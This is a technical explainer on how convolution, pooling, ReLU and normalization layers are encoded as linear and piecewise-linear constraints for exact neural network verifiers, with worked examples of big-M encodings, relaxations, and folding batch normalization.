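# Translating convolutional, pooling, residual and normalization layers into piecewise-linear constraints

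## What does an exact verifier need to know about each layer?

A neural network verifier checks whether a trained network's outputs meet a user-supplied condition for every input in a user-supplied region. It either finds an input in the region whose output breaks the condition or proves that there is none. Testing can find such an input but can't prove that there is none, because the region normally contains infinitely many inputs.

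In an early example from aviation, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) analyzes 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It proves, among other things, that the advisory "clear of conflict" is never given when an intruder is close enough and on a collision course. Those networks consist of weighted sums and one simple non-linear function, the ReLU. Image networks contain more kinds of layers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks that include a 138-million-parameter classifier with convolutions and max-pooling, and others with residual connections and batch normalization. Before a verifier can reason about such a network, each of these layers must be translated into constraints that a solver can handle.

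Exact verifiers are usually called complete. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) explains that a complete verifier, given enough time, answers every question about the network's possible outputs, while an incomplete one works with an approximation and must leave some questions unanswered.

### The query

A verifier turns its task into a set of constraints, called the query, with one variable for each input, intermediate value and output of the network. Some constraints confine the inputs to the region, others tie each layer's outputs to its inputs, and the rest state the *opposite* of the property. Any assignment of numbers that meets them all is a counterexample. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) calls the result SAT (satisfiable) if such an assignment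 exists, which means the property fails, and UNSAT if not.

For example, a verifier might check a classifier of handwritten digits on an image of a 7. The input region might allow every pixel to change by up to 0.1, and the property might be that the output for 7 stays larger than the other nine outputs. The negated property is then a disjunction (an "or") of nine linear inequalities: the output for 0 is at least the output for 7, or the output for 1 is, and so on.

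*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the field's standard language for describing the input region and the negated property. The network is stored in a separate model file, and each verifier constructs the layer constraints itself. Two verifiers can therefore read the same files and translate the same layer differently.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives two conditions for a correct translation. Every input-output pair that the layer can produce must satisfy the constraints; otherwise, the verifier may "prove" a false property. Every solution of the constraints must also be a pair that the layer can produce, or the verifier may report counterexamples that the network never exhibits.

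All this holds over the real numbers, so "complete" means complete in exact arithmetic. Deployed networks, however, run in floating-point arithmetic. Roy and colleagues point out that many solvers ignore the difference, and their language now lets users explicitly permit this in a query. The 2026 competition re-ran each reported counterexample through a fixed reference implementation, but Ladner and colleagues concede that numerical details can still change the status of cases very close to the boundary.

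### Affine layers and piecewise-linear layers

An affine map is a function of the form Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants. After training, W and b are fixed, so each output adds one linear equation to the query. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and 1 and constant 1 adds y = 2x₁ + x₂ + 1. If a network had only affine layers, and the region and negated property were sets of linear inequalities, the query would be a linear program, which solvers handle efficiently even at large sizes.

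A network with only affine layers would be useless for most purposes, since a chain of affine maps is just another affine map. The non-linear layers make verification hard, and most of the common ones are piecewise-linear. A layer is piecewise-linear if its input space splits into finitely many polyhedra (regions cut out by linear inequalities) and the layer is affine on each of them. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu et al., 2020) applies the same definition to whole networks. For each piece, the query must include the region and the affine formula that applies there.

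The ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the simplest useful case. It computes y = max(x, 0), and its exact translation is

(x ≥ 0 and y = x) or (x ≤ 0 and y = 0).

The two halves are the unit's active and inactive phases. They overlap at x = 0, where both give y = 0, and *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) lets the unit count as being in either phase there. The overlap does no harm and avoids strict inequalities, which linear solvers handle less easily.

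The "or" between each ReLU's two phases makes exact verification hard to solve. If the phase of every ReLU is fixed, the problem is a linear program, but Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete when the phases are left open. A naive search over n ReLUs may have to solve 2ⁿ linear programs.

### The same ReLU with a 0/1 variable

Optimization software usually has no "or", but it does allow variables that must be whole numbers. Suppose that x is known to lie between l and u, with l < 0 < u. Tjeng and colleagues then write the ReLU with one extra variable a:

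y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ ua, y ≤ x − l(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}.

Setting a = 1 gives the active phase. The last inequality becomes y ≤ x, which together with y ≥ x implies y = x, and y ≥ 0 then implies x ≥ 0. The remaining constraint, y ≤ u, holds anyway.

When a = 0, the constraints y ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0 force y = 0, and y ≥ x then forces x ≤ 0. The last inequality becomes y ≤ x − l, which already holds because y = 0 and x ≥ l. This is the inactive phase, so the two values of a reproduce exactly the two cases of the disjunction.

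Such inequalities are called big-M constraints, after the large constant M that switches one off when it should not apply. Here u and −l play that role. Any valid bounds give an exact encoding, even l = −100 and u = 100 for an input that never leaves [−4, 4], but loose bounds slow the solver down because of how it uses the encoding.

A solver typically begins with a relaxation, which is a looser, purely linear version of the constraints. For the big-M form, the obvious relaxation lets the binary variable a take any value between 0 and 1. If the relaxed query has no solution, neither does the exact one, so solving a single linear program is enough. At x = 0 the true output is 0, but with bounds of ±4 the relaxation allows y up to 2 (take a = ½). With bounds of ±100 it allows y up to 50, which is so loose that it rules out little.

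Eliminating a from the relaxed constraints leaves three inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

For a ReLU y = max(0, x) with input bounds l < 0 < u, the linear constraints enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u) in a plot of y against x. Ehlers used this triangle in his verifier. It is the convex hull of the ReLU on [l, u], and so the tightest convex relaxation that considers only x and y. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) warn in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* that it is not the tightest for a whole neuron. Relaxations that also consider the several inputs feeding x can be tighter, but they need more variables or many more inequalities.

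### Bounds and stable units

Good bounds can also remove the choice. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is active for every input in the region, and the query can use the constraint y = x. If u ≤ 0, it can use y = 0. Such a unit is stable and needs neither a disjunction nor a 0/1 variable. A unit with l < 0 < u is unstable.

Interval arithmetic is the least computationally demanding way to get bounds. It passes intervals through the network one layer at a time. For a weighted sum, the lower bound uses the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight; the upper bound does the reverse. A ReLU turns [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. In one of Albarghouthi's examples, x₁ is in [0, 1], x₂ is in [2, 3], and a neuron computes 2x₁ + x₂ followed by a ReLU. The sum is in [2, 5], so the ReLU is stably active and the verifier doesn't need to branch on it.

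Interval arithmetic never produces bounds so narrow that they exclude a real counterexample, but its bounds are often too wide because it doesn't track how values depend on each other. For x in [0, 1], it bounds x + (−x) by [−1, 1], although the answer is always 0. Minimizing and maximizing each value with a linear program gives tighter bounds but takes longer. Tjeng and colleagues start with intervals and use linear programs only for units whose phase is still undetermined.

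Tighter bounds speed up verification. On one classifier of handwritten digits, the mean time was 3.5 seconds with bounds computed only for the small region around each test image, and 58 seconds with looser bounds that covered all valid images. With the looser bounds, the mean number of search nodes also rose from about 2 to about 650.

### Three ways to search the same constraints

Verifiers based on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combine a logical search over phases with a solver for linear arithmetic. In the simplest version, Ehlers's tool Planet assigns phases step by step and uses a linear program to check whether the partial assignment can still lead to a solution. If it can't, Planet records that combination of phases and never tries it again. Reluplex delays assigning phases. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, temporarily lets them violate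 y = max(x, 0), and repairs the violations during the search. It splits a ReLU into its two phases only if the repairs fail. Marabou, which grew out of Reluplex, still delays splitting, although Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) report in *Marabou 2.0* that a newer procedure has replaced the original repair step.

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) verifiers write every unstable unit in big-M form and pass the result to a general-purpose optimizer. The optimizer solves the relaxation, and if a unit's binary variable a comes out as a fraction, it can split the problem into two cases, a = 0 and a = 1. Tjeng and colleagues reported that their MILP verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest harmful change to an image. However, MILP is not faster on every query. Marabou 2.0 has a mode that sends its constraints to the commercial optimizer Gurobi,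 which Wu and colleagues justify by observing that Gurobi and their own search tend to do well on different queries.

Branch-and-bound verifiers treat the task as minimization. They rewrite the property so that it holds exactly when a single output is positive, then use a relaxation to compute a lower bound on that output. If the bound is above zero, the case contains no counterexample, so the verifier discards it. Otherwise it splits the case, either by fixing the phase of a ReLU or by cutting the input region in two, and computes new bounds for the parts. The leading tools compute these bounds by propagating linear functions through the layers on a graphics processor, without a general linear-programming solver. For an unstable ReLU, they keep the upper edge of the triangle and replace the two lower edges with a single lower bound, y ≥ αx. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional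 Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains that α can be any number from 0 to 1, so the verifier can tune it to improve the bound.

These families overlap. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) showed that Reluplex and Planet are both special cases of branch and bound. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, is a branch-and-bound verifier that uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, runs fast bound computations inside an SMT-style search. This overlap is convenient for anyone translating a layer, because all of these tools use the same facts: the linear formula for each phase, the region where it applies, bounds on the inputs, and a relaxation to use until the phase is fixed.

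### A query small enough to solve by hand

Bunel and colleagues use a network with two inputs and two ReLUs as their running example. With the variables renamed, the query is:

- input region: −2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and −2 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2
- first affine layer: s₁ = x₁ + x₂ and s₂ = −x₁ − x₂
- ReLUs: r₁ = max(s₁, 0) and r₂ = max(s₂, 0)
- output: z = −r₁ − r₂
- negated property: z ≤ −5

The property to prove is thus z > −5. Interval arithmetic puts s₁ and s₂ in [−4, 4], so both ReLUs are unstable. It then puts r₁ and r₂ in [0, 4] and z in [−8, 0]. Since the interval for z contains −5, these bounds neither prove nor refute the property.

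The verifier splits on the first ReLU. If it is active, then s₁ ≥ 0 and r₁ = s₁. The two sums are negatives of each other, so s₂ ≤ 0 and r₂ = 0. That leaves z = −s₁, which is at least −4 and contradicts z ≤ −5. If the first ReLU is inactive, then s₁ ≤ 0 and r₁ = 0, so s₂ ≥ 0 and r₂ = s₂. Then z = −s₂, which is also at least −4. Both cases contradict z ≤ −5, so the query is UNSAT and the property holds. The verifier checks two cases instead of four because the linear equations fix the second ReLU's phase once the first is chosen.

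The triangle relaxation avoids even that split. With l = −4 and u = 4, the upper edges of the two triangles are r₁ ≤ (s₁ + 4)/2 and r₂ ≤ (s₂ + 4)/2. Adding them cancels s₁ and s₂ and gives r₁ + r₂ ≤ 4, so z ≥ −4. Reluplex uses a looser relaxation that only caps each output at u, which allows r₁ = r₂ = 4 and z = −8, so it would have to split.

If the property were z > −3 instead, the query would use z ≤ −3 and would be SAT, because the input x₁ = x₂ = 2 gives z = −4. A relaxation alone could not have established this, since the triangles also allow x₁ = x₂ = 0 with r₁ = r₂ = 2 and z = −4, although the real network outputs 0 at that input. An exact verifier has to run any candidate through the real network and continue splitting if the candidate is spurious.

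### Which layers need a choice

The table sorts common layers by what they add to a query. No finite set of linear cases exactly represents the layers in the last row, so a verifier that works with linear constraints has to enclose them in approximations. But a softmax at the end of a classifier does not change which output is largest, and Huchette and colleagues note that verification can leave it out.

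| What the layer adds to the query | Layers |
|---|---|
| Linear equations only (affine) | fully connected, convolution, average pooling, batch normalization at inference, dropout at inference, residual addition |
| A choice between linear cases (piecewise-linear) | ReLU, leaky ReLU, absolute value, hard tanh, hard sigmoid, max-pooling, maxout |
| No exact linear description (not piecewise-linear) | sigmoid, tanh, softmax |

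## How does a convolution become a set of linear equations?

A convolution computes each output from a small window of the input, using the same weights at every window position. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) describes it as a linear transformation that is sparse (few inputs contribute to each output) and reuses its parameters. Because it is linear, the layer adds one linear equation per output to the verifier's query. Sparsity and parameter reuse affect how the verifier can store the layer, but they don't change these equations.

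### The equation for one output

An image enters a network as one or more grids of numbers, called channels. A color image has three, for red, green and blue. A kernel, or filter, is a small array of weights, for example 3×3 for each input channel. A convolutional layer places the kernel over part of the input, multiplies each weight by the value under it, and adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It then moves the kernel and repeats the calculation. Each kernel produces one output channel.

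Four settings determine which inputs each output depends on. The documentation of PyTorch's *Conv2d*, a widely used implementation, defines them as follows:

- The stride s is the distance between neighboring kernel positions.
- The padding p is the width of a border, normally of zeros, around the input.
- The dilation d is the spacing between the kernel's elements, with d = 1 for an ordinary kernel.
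- The number of groups g splits the channels into g sets, and each output channel uses only the input channels in its own set.

For a k×k kernel, the output in channel o, row i and column j is

y[o, i, j] = b[o] + Σ K[o, c, u, v] · x[c, si + du − p, sj + dv − p].

The sum runs over the input channels c in o's group and over u and v from 0 to k − 1. Rows and columns count from 0, and x is 0 wherever the index falls in the border. K and b are constants, so this is a linear equation. An input of height H gives ⌊(H + 2p − d(k − 1) − 1)/s⌋ + 1 output rows, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The same formula, with the width in place of H, gives the number of columns.

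In signal processing, a convolution flips the kernel before applying it. Deep-learning libraries skip the flip, and Dumoulin and Visin point out that this makes no difference when the network learns the kernel. But a verifier receives the kernel after training, so flipping it would encode a different network.

### A 3×3 input and a 2×2 kernel

*Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) illustrates convolution with a 3×3 input and a 2×2 kernel, at stride 1 and without padding. The same sizes are small enough to write out in full. Number the inputs x₁ to x₉ from left to right and top to bottom, and let the kernel have k₁ and k₂ in its top row and k₃ and k₄ in its bottom row. The kernel fits in four positions, so there are four outputs and the matrix is 4×9:

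| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ | x₇ | x₈ | x₉ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | k₁ | k₂ | 0 | k₃ | k₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y₂ | 0 | k₁ | k₂ | 0 | k₃ | k₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | k₁ | k₂ | 0 | k₃ | k₄ | 0 |
| y₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | k₁ | k₂ | 0 | k₃ | k₄ |

Sixteen of the 36 entries are non-zero, and they contain only four different weights. The central input x₅ lies in all four windows, while each corner input lies in one.

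Now let the input rows be (1, 0, 2), (3, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 1), the kernel rows (1, 2) and (−1, −2), and the bias 1. The outputs are:

- y₁ = 1·1 + 2·0 − 1·3 − 2·1 + 1 = −3
- y₂ = 1·0 + 2·2 − 1·1 − 2·0 + 1 = 4
- y₃ = 1·3 + 2·1 − 1·0 − 2·2 + 1 = 2
- y₄ = 1·1 + 2·0 − 1·2 − 2·1 + 1 = −2

In a query, the inputs remain variables, so the first of the four equations is y₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ − x₄ − 2x₅ + 1.

### How the settings change the matrix

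Zero padding removes terms from the equations of windows that overlap the border. With a border one cell wide, the example has 16 outputs. The first window covers three zeros and x₁, so its equation is y = −2x₁ + 1. The equations have 36 non-zero weights in total, rather than 64 (four for each output). The border adds no variables, and its zeros stay fixed even when the input region lets every pixel change. Zero padding can interfere with merging a batch normalization layer into the convolution that follows. PyTorch also offers padding that copies nearby or opposite pixels instead of using zeros. The equations stay linear because each copied pixel's weight is added to the weight of the original pixel.

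A larger stride deletes rows of the matrix. Dumoulin and Visin explain that moving the kernel two cells at a time gives the same result as moving it one cell at a time and discarding every other output. At stride 2, the unpadded example keeps only y₁, so five of the nine inputs have no effect on the layer's output.

Dilation moves the non-zero entries apart. With d = 2, the 2×2 kernel covers only the four corners of the 3×3 input, which gives one equation, y = x₁ + 2x₃ − x₇ − 2x₉ + 1. Grouped convolution sets whole blocks of the matrix to zero, because an output has no weights for channels outside its group.

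### Average pooling, flattening and dropout

Average pooling replaces each window with its mean, one channel at a time. This is a convolution whose weights are all 1/k², or ¼ for a 2×2 window. On the numerical input above, at stride 1, it gives 1.25, 0.75, 1.5 and 1. Near a padded border, the divisor depends on whether the mean includes the padding zeros, but it is constant either way. Max-pooling instead takes the largest value in each window, which requires a choice between linear cases.

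Flattening rearranges a stack of grids into one long list, usually before a fully connected layer. A verifier can write this as equations of the form y = x or renumber the variables. Dropout sets random values to zero during training, but at inference it passes its input through unchanged (older versions multiply it by a fixed constant), so dropout adds at most one trivial equation per value.

### Fifty million entries, mostly zero

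For example, a layer might apply 16 filters, each 3×3, to a 32×32 color image with a one-cell border, so that the output is also 32×32. The layer has 32·32·3 = 3,072 inputs and 32·32·16 = 16,384 outputs, so the full matrix relating them has 50,331,648 entries. Each output depends on at most 3·3·3 = 27 inputs, so at most 442,368 entries, or less than 1%, are non-zero. The layer has only 432 weights and 16 biases.

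The exact count is a little lower because multiplications by the padding's zeros drop out. *A Simple Sparse Matrix Vector Multiplication Approach to Padded Convolution* (Chaudhry, 2024) derives a formula for the number that remain. Along each axis of this example, 30 kernel positions cover three real cells each and the two end positions cover two each, for a total of 94. Each pair of an input channel and a filter then needs 94² = 8,836 entries, and the 48 pairs need 424,128 in total.

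At eight bytes per number, storing the full matrix would take about 400 megabytes, while storing only the non-zero values would take about 3.4 megabytes, plus space for their positions. Solvers for linear constraints normally store the matrix the second way. One standard format, compressed sparse row, stores each row's non-zero values along with their column numbers.

Software that only needs to evaluate or bound the layer can avoid the large matrix. It copies each window of the input into a column of a smaller matrix, then multiplies the kernel, written as a row, by that matrix. In the 3×3 example, a row of four weights multiplies a 4×4 matrix of copied inputs. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021) uses this unfolding to compute verification bounds.

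### Why weight sharing saves no variables

The 448 parameters enter the query as constants, so having few of them does not make the query small. In the worked example, y₂ and y₃ have identical weights, but y₂ is 4 and y₃ is 2 because they cover different parts of the image. The query needs a separate variable for each. Ehlers treats a convolutional layer as a set of ordinary linear nodes that happen to share some weights, and says that such layers "do not have to be treated differently". The 16-filter layer therefore adds 16,384 output variables and as many equations.

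A verifier can eliminate those variables by substituting each weighted sum into the ReLU that follows. This works for any affine layer, whether or not it shares weights.

The convolution's equations are affine, so they add no case splits. In *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018) give a mixed-integer encoding with one linear equation for each convolution output. It uses 0/1 variables only for the ReLUs and max-pooling that follow.

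The 16-filter layer feeds 16,384 ReLUs, and a version with 64 filters would feed 65,536. The bounds determine how many of these need a split. In the small example, the kernel's weights have absolute values that sum to 6, so if every input can change by up to 0.1, every output can change by up to 0.6. All four outputs then keep their signs, so the four ReLUs after them are stable. If the inputs can change by up to 0.4, the outputs can change by up to 2.4. Then y₃ is in [−0.4, 4.4] and y₄ is in [−4.4, 0.4], so two of the four ReLUs are unstable, even though the same kernel produces all four outputs.

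### Bound computations that keep the windows small

Convolutional structure has been most useful for computing bounds. DeepPoly, a widely used method, starts with a linear bound on a neuron in terms of the previous layer's neurons. It then substitutes bounds for those neurons, and repeats this layer by layer back to the input. Each substitution multiplies a matrix of coefficients by the matrix of the next layer back, and with convolutions most entries in both matrices are zero.

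*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) presents GPUPoly, which runs DeepPoly on a graphics processor and computes only the coefficients that can be non-zero. If a neuron depends on a window of width W in one layer, it depends on a window of width (W − 1)s + k in the layer before, where s is the stride and k is the kernel width. In the paper's example, going backwards through a 3×3 kernel and then a 2×2 kernel gives a 4×4 window in each of two channels. GPUPoly stores those 32 coefficients as a small dense block, instead of one for each of the layer's 72 neurons. The saving shrinks with depth as the windows grow. With 3×3 kernels at stride 1, a window is wider than a 32-pixel image after 16 layers.

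Müller and colleagues report that GPUPoly is between 190 and 68,000 times faster than DeepPoly running on a conventional processor. Little of this speedup is clearly due to convolutional structure. DeepPoly already skipped zeros by storing each coefficient with its neuron's index, though in a format that suits graphics processors badly. On handwritten digits, GPUPoly was about 900 times faster for a fully connected network and about 1,000 times faster for a normally trained convolutional one. The largest gains came on convolutional networks trained to be provably robust. Such training probably leaves more ReLUs stable, and GPUPoly stops substituting early for stable units. Small blocks more clearly save memory. Müller and colleagues found that standard matrix multiplication ran out of memory on networks of about 170,000 neurons.

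Storing each shared weight only once is harder, because bounds lose the sharing when they pass back through a ReLU. In the example with changes of 0.4, the upper bounds on the four ReLUs have slopes of 0, 1, 0.92 and 0.08. Passing a later convolution's bound back through these ReLUs multiplies each kernel weight by a different slope at each position. Scepter, a tool described in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), therefore uses two formats. It stores each kernel weight once in a convolution's own matrix, but keeps separate coefficients for each window in a bound that has passed through a ReLU. Its storage scheme comes from *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025), which argues that standard sparse formats suit this work badly because they treat missing entries as zero and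 require either equal-sized blocks or no structure at all. Bounds often start at plus or minus infinity, and block sizes vary with the layers.

Scepter completed DeepPoly on an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons, while the largest network that any competing implementation completed had about 968,000. On the networks each competing tool could also handle, Scepter was on average 5.7 times faster than auto_LiRPA, the bound-computing library behind α,β-CROWN, and 6.6 times faster than GPUPoly. Both of those tools already exploit convolutional windows. Singh and colleagues attribute most of the speedup to working out the layout of every matrix once per architecture instead of during each run.

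GPUPoly and Scepter are incomplete on their own, but branch-and-bound verifiers need bounds like these for every case.

### Removing part of the convolution

Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022) observe in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* that verifiers usually reduce a convolutional network to a fully connected one and lose its compactness. Their method, CNN-Abs, uses the convolutional structure to shrink the query. It first computes bounds for the neurons of one late convolutional or max-pooling layer. It then cuts the connections into that layer, lets each neuron in the layer take any value within its bounds, and deletes every hidden neuron that no longer affects the output. If this smaller query is UNSAT, so is the original. If it is SAT, CNN-Abs tests the counterexample on the original network. If the counterexample fails there, CNN-Abs restores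 some of the connections and tries again.

The worked example shows how a false counterexample can arise. With input changes of up to 0.1, y₁ is in [−3.6, −2.4] and y₃ is in [1.4, 2.6], so their sum could reach 0.2 if they varied independently. But x₄ and x₅ cancel in the true sum, which is x₁ + 2x₂ − x₇ − 2x₈ + 2 and never exceeds −0.4. A verifier using only the bounds could not prove that the sum is negative, but it could after restoring the equations for y₁ and y₃. The method suits convolutions because these two equations involve only six of the nine inputs, whereas restoring even one output of a fully connected layer would generally bring back all nine and everything they depend on.

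Ostrovsky and colleagues added CNN-Abs to the complete verifier Marabou and ran 900 robustness queries on three digit classifiers with about 2,700 to 4,600 neurons. With a one-hour limit, the combination solved 1.13 times as many queries as Marabou alone. On queries that both solved, the average time fell by 15.7% and the median by 24.6%. The benefit was almost entirely on UNSAT queries, including 61 on which Marabou alone ran out of time. On SAT queries, CNN-Abs often had to rebuild the whole network, so it gained nothing. CNN-Abs also introduced tighter bounds for max-pooling, which may account for part of the improvement.

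## Which normalization layers can be folded away, and which cannot?

Normalization layers rescale the values inside a network, mainly to make training faster and more stable. Batch normalization, the usual kind in convolutional networks, computes

y = γ(z − μ)/s + β, with s = √(σ² + ε).

Here z is the layer's input, μ and σ² are a mean and a variance, γ and β are learned constants, and ε is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. If μ and σ² are constants too, the layer is affine, and a verifier can merge it into a neighboring affine layer, a step called folding. If the network computes μ and σ² from the current input, the layer is generally not even piecewise-linear.

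### Training mode and inference mode

During training, batch normalization computes μ and σ² from the current batch, the group of examples that the network processes together, so each example's output depends on the others in its batch. Suppose that γ = 6, β = 1, ε is negligible and the batch holds two examples. If their values are 5 and 1, then μ = 3 and s = 2, so the 5 becomes 7. If the values are 5 and 9, then μ = 7 and s = 2, so the same 5 becomes −5. A network in this mode is not a function of a single input, so the usual query makes no sense for it.

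During training, the layer also keeps running averages of μ and σ². At inference it uses these averages, now fixed, so the network must be in inference mode for verification. In a convolutional network, each channel has its own μ, σ², γ and β, which apply at every position in that channel.

### Merging the constants

Suppose that the layer before the normalization computes z = Wx + b. Substituting this into the formula gives

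y = (γ/s)(Wx + b − μ) + β = W'x + b',

where W' = (γ/s)W and b' = (γ/s)(b − μ) + β. If the layer has several outputs, each row of W and each entry of b uses the constants for its own output.

For example, let z = 2x + 1, μ = 3, s = 2, γ = 6 and β = 1. Then γ/s = 3, so W' = 3·2 = 6 and b' = 3(1 − 3) + 1 = −5, and the two layers together compute y = 6x − 5. At x = 2, the original layers give z = 5 and then y = 7, and the folded formula also gives 12 − 5 = 7.

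A verifier can instead keep z and add the equation y = 3z − 8. Both versions are exact over the real numbers, although folding can change the rounding errors on a computer. Folding removes one variable and one equation per value, or 16,384 of each for the earlier 16-filter layer. It does not tighten interval bounds, because interval arithmetic is already exact when it scales and shifts a single variable.

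The normalization affects which ReLUs are stable. For x in [0, 1], z is in [1, 3], so a ReLU applied directly to z would be stably active. But the normalized value y is in [−5, 1], so a ReLU applied to y is unstable.

Folding needs only the network's own constants. In *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, Song, Luan and colleagues (2026) describe a protocol in which the model's owner keeps the weights secret from the person who supplies the input. They note that the owner could fold batch normalization before the protocol starts, without changing the protocol.

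### Where the layer sits

A normalization layer directly after a convolution can be folded into that convolution. The verifier multiplies each output channel's kernel by that channel's γ/s and adjusts its bias. For example, folding the normalization above into the earlier convolution, which has kernel rows (1, 2) and (−1, −2) and bias 1, gives kernel rows (3, 6) and (−3, −6) and bias −5. The first output of the numerical example was −3, which the normalization turns into 3·(−3) − 8 = −17, and the folded convolution gives −17 directly. Every window still shares the same weights. Zero padding does not affect the folding, because the normalization acts on the convolution's outputs and the padding surrounds its inputs.

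A normalization layer that follows a ReLU cannot be folded backward into the weights before the ReLU. With r = max(z, 0), the normalization computes y = 3r − 8, so y = −8 when r = 0. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so no change to the earlier weights can produce this value. The verifier can instead fold the normalization forward into the next layer. If the next neuron computes 2y + 1, substituting for y gives 2(3r − 8) + 1 = 6r − 15.

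Branches restrict folding in both directions. If a second branch uses z before the normalization, folding backward would give that branch the wrong input, which at x = 2 would be 7 instead of 5. If several layers use y, the verifier can fold forward only if all of them are affine, and it must change every one. If one of them is a ReLU, for example, the verifier can instead keep y = 3z − 8 as a separate equation, which is exact wherever the normalization appears.

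### The problem at a zero-padded border

Forward folding is also awkward when the next layer is a convolution with zero padding. The network pads after normalizing, so the border contains 0 rather than the −8 that normalization would produce from a 0. The −8 therefore contributes to the output only through kernel cells that lie inside the image.

If the normalization computes ar + c and the next convolution has kernel K and bias b, the folded weights are aK. The folded bias is b plus, for each input channel, c times the sum of the kernel weights that fall inside the image. This sum covers the whole kernel except near the border, where some weights fall outside the image.

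Take the same kernel and bias with a 3×3 input and a border one cell wide, and put y = 3r − 8 before it. The 16 outputs then need these biases, arranged by position:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 17 | 25 | 25 | 9 |
| **Row 2** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Row 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Row 4** | −15 | −23 | −23 | −7 |

For example, the top-left output was −2x₁ + 1 without the normalization and is −2(3r₁ − 8) + 1 = −6r₁ + 17 with it. Using the interior bias of 1 there would make the output wrong by 16.

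The result is still affine, so a verifier that writes one equation per output can use these biases directly, but a standard convolutional layer cannot store them because it has only one bias per output channel. One remedy is to pad with −c/a, here 8/3, instead of 0. The normalization maps 8/3 to 0, so the folded convolution with a single bias is then correct everywhere. This works unless γ = 0, because then a = 0.

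### A sign function turns the layer into a threshold

Binarized networks restrict weights and hidden values to −1 and +1, which saves memory and computation. Their hidden layers typically compute a weighted sum z, normalize it and take the sign, with +1 for zero or above. The output is therefore +1 exactly when

γ(z − μ)/s + β ≥ 0.

Since s is positive, this is the same as γ(z − μ) ≥ −βs. Dividing by γ leaves one threshold, t = μ − βs/γ, but the direction depends on γ:

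- If γ > 0, the output is +1 when z ≥ t.
- If γ < 0, the output is +1 when z ≤ t, because dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality.
- If γ = 0, the output is always the sign of β.

With the constants used above, t = 3 − 2/6 = 8/3, and the output is +1 when z ≥ 8/3. Changing γ to −6 moves the threshold to 10/3 and reverses the test to z ≤ 10/3. An encoder that always writes "≥" would encode every channel with a negative γ incorrectly.

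The threshold becomes even simpler if the inputs are also −1 or +1 and there is no bias. For a neuron with nine inputs, of which m match the sign of their weight, z = m − (9 − m) = 2m − 9. The condition z ≥ 8/3 means that at least six of the nine match, so checking it takes only a count, with no multiplication, division or square root. The sign function still has two phases, so the query needs a choice between them. Because z can only be an odd whole number, the case z < 8/3 is the same as z ≤ 1, which avoids a strict inequality.

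### Why other normalizations are different

Several other layers compute their statistics from the current example, even at inference:

- Layer normalization uses the mean and standard deviation of all the features of one example. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, it treats each position in the text separately.
- Group normalization uses the values in one group of an image's channels.
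- Instance normalization uses the values in a single channel of one image.
- RMS normalization divides by the root mean square of the features and does not subtract the mean.

Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, since the mean is a linear function of the inputs. With three inputs, x₁ − μ is ⅔x₁ − ⅓x₂ − ⅓x₃. The learned scale and shift are affine, so a verifier can fold them into the next layer. Dividing by the standard deviation is nonlinear in the inputs, so it cannot be folded in the same way.

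A small RMS normalization shows why. Let it have two inputs, x and a second one fixed at 1, and ignore ε. The first output is

y = x/√((x² + 1)/2).

The output is 0 at x = 0, 1 at x = 1 and 1.4 at x = 7. The slope is √2/(x² + 1)^(3/2), which falls from about 1.41 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 1 and 0.004 at x = 7. Because the slope keeps changing as x grows, no part of the curve is straight, and a verifier cannot represent the layer exactly with any finite number of linear cases.

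### Training or editing the division away

One remedy is to change the network, as *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) does by replacing layer normalization with w(x − μ) + b, which keeps the centering but drops the division by the standard deviation. This version is affine, so it can be folded into the next layer. For example, if that layer's weights on three centered inputs are (4, 1, 1), folding subtracts their mean of 2 and gives weights of (2, −1, −1) on the original inputs.

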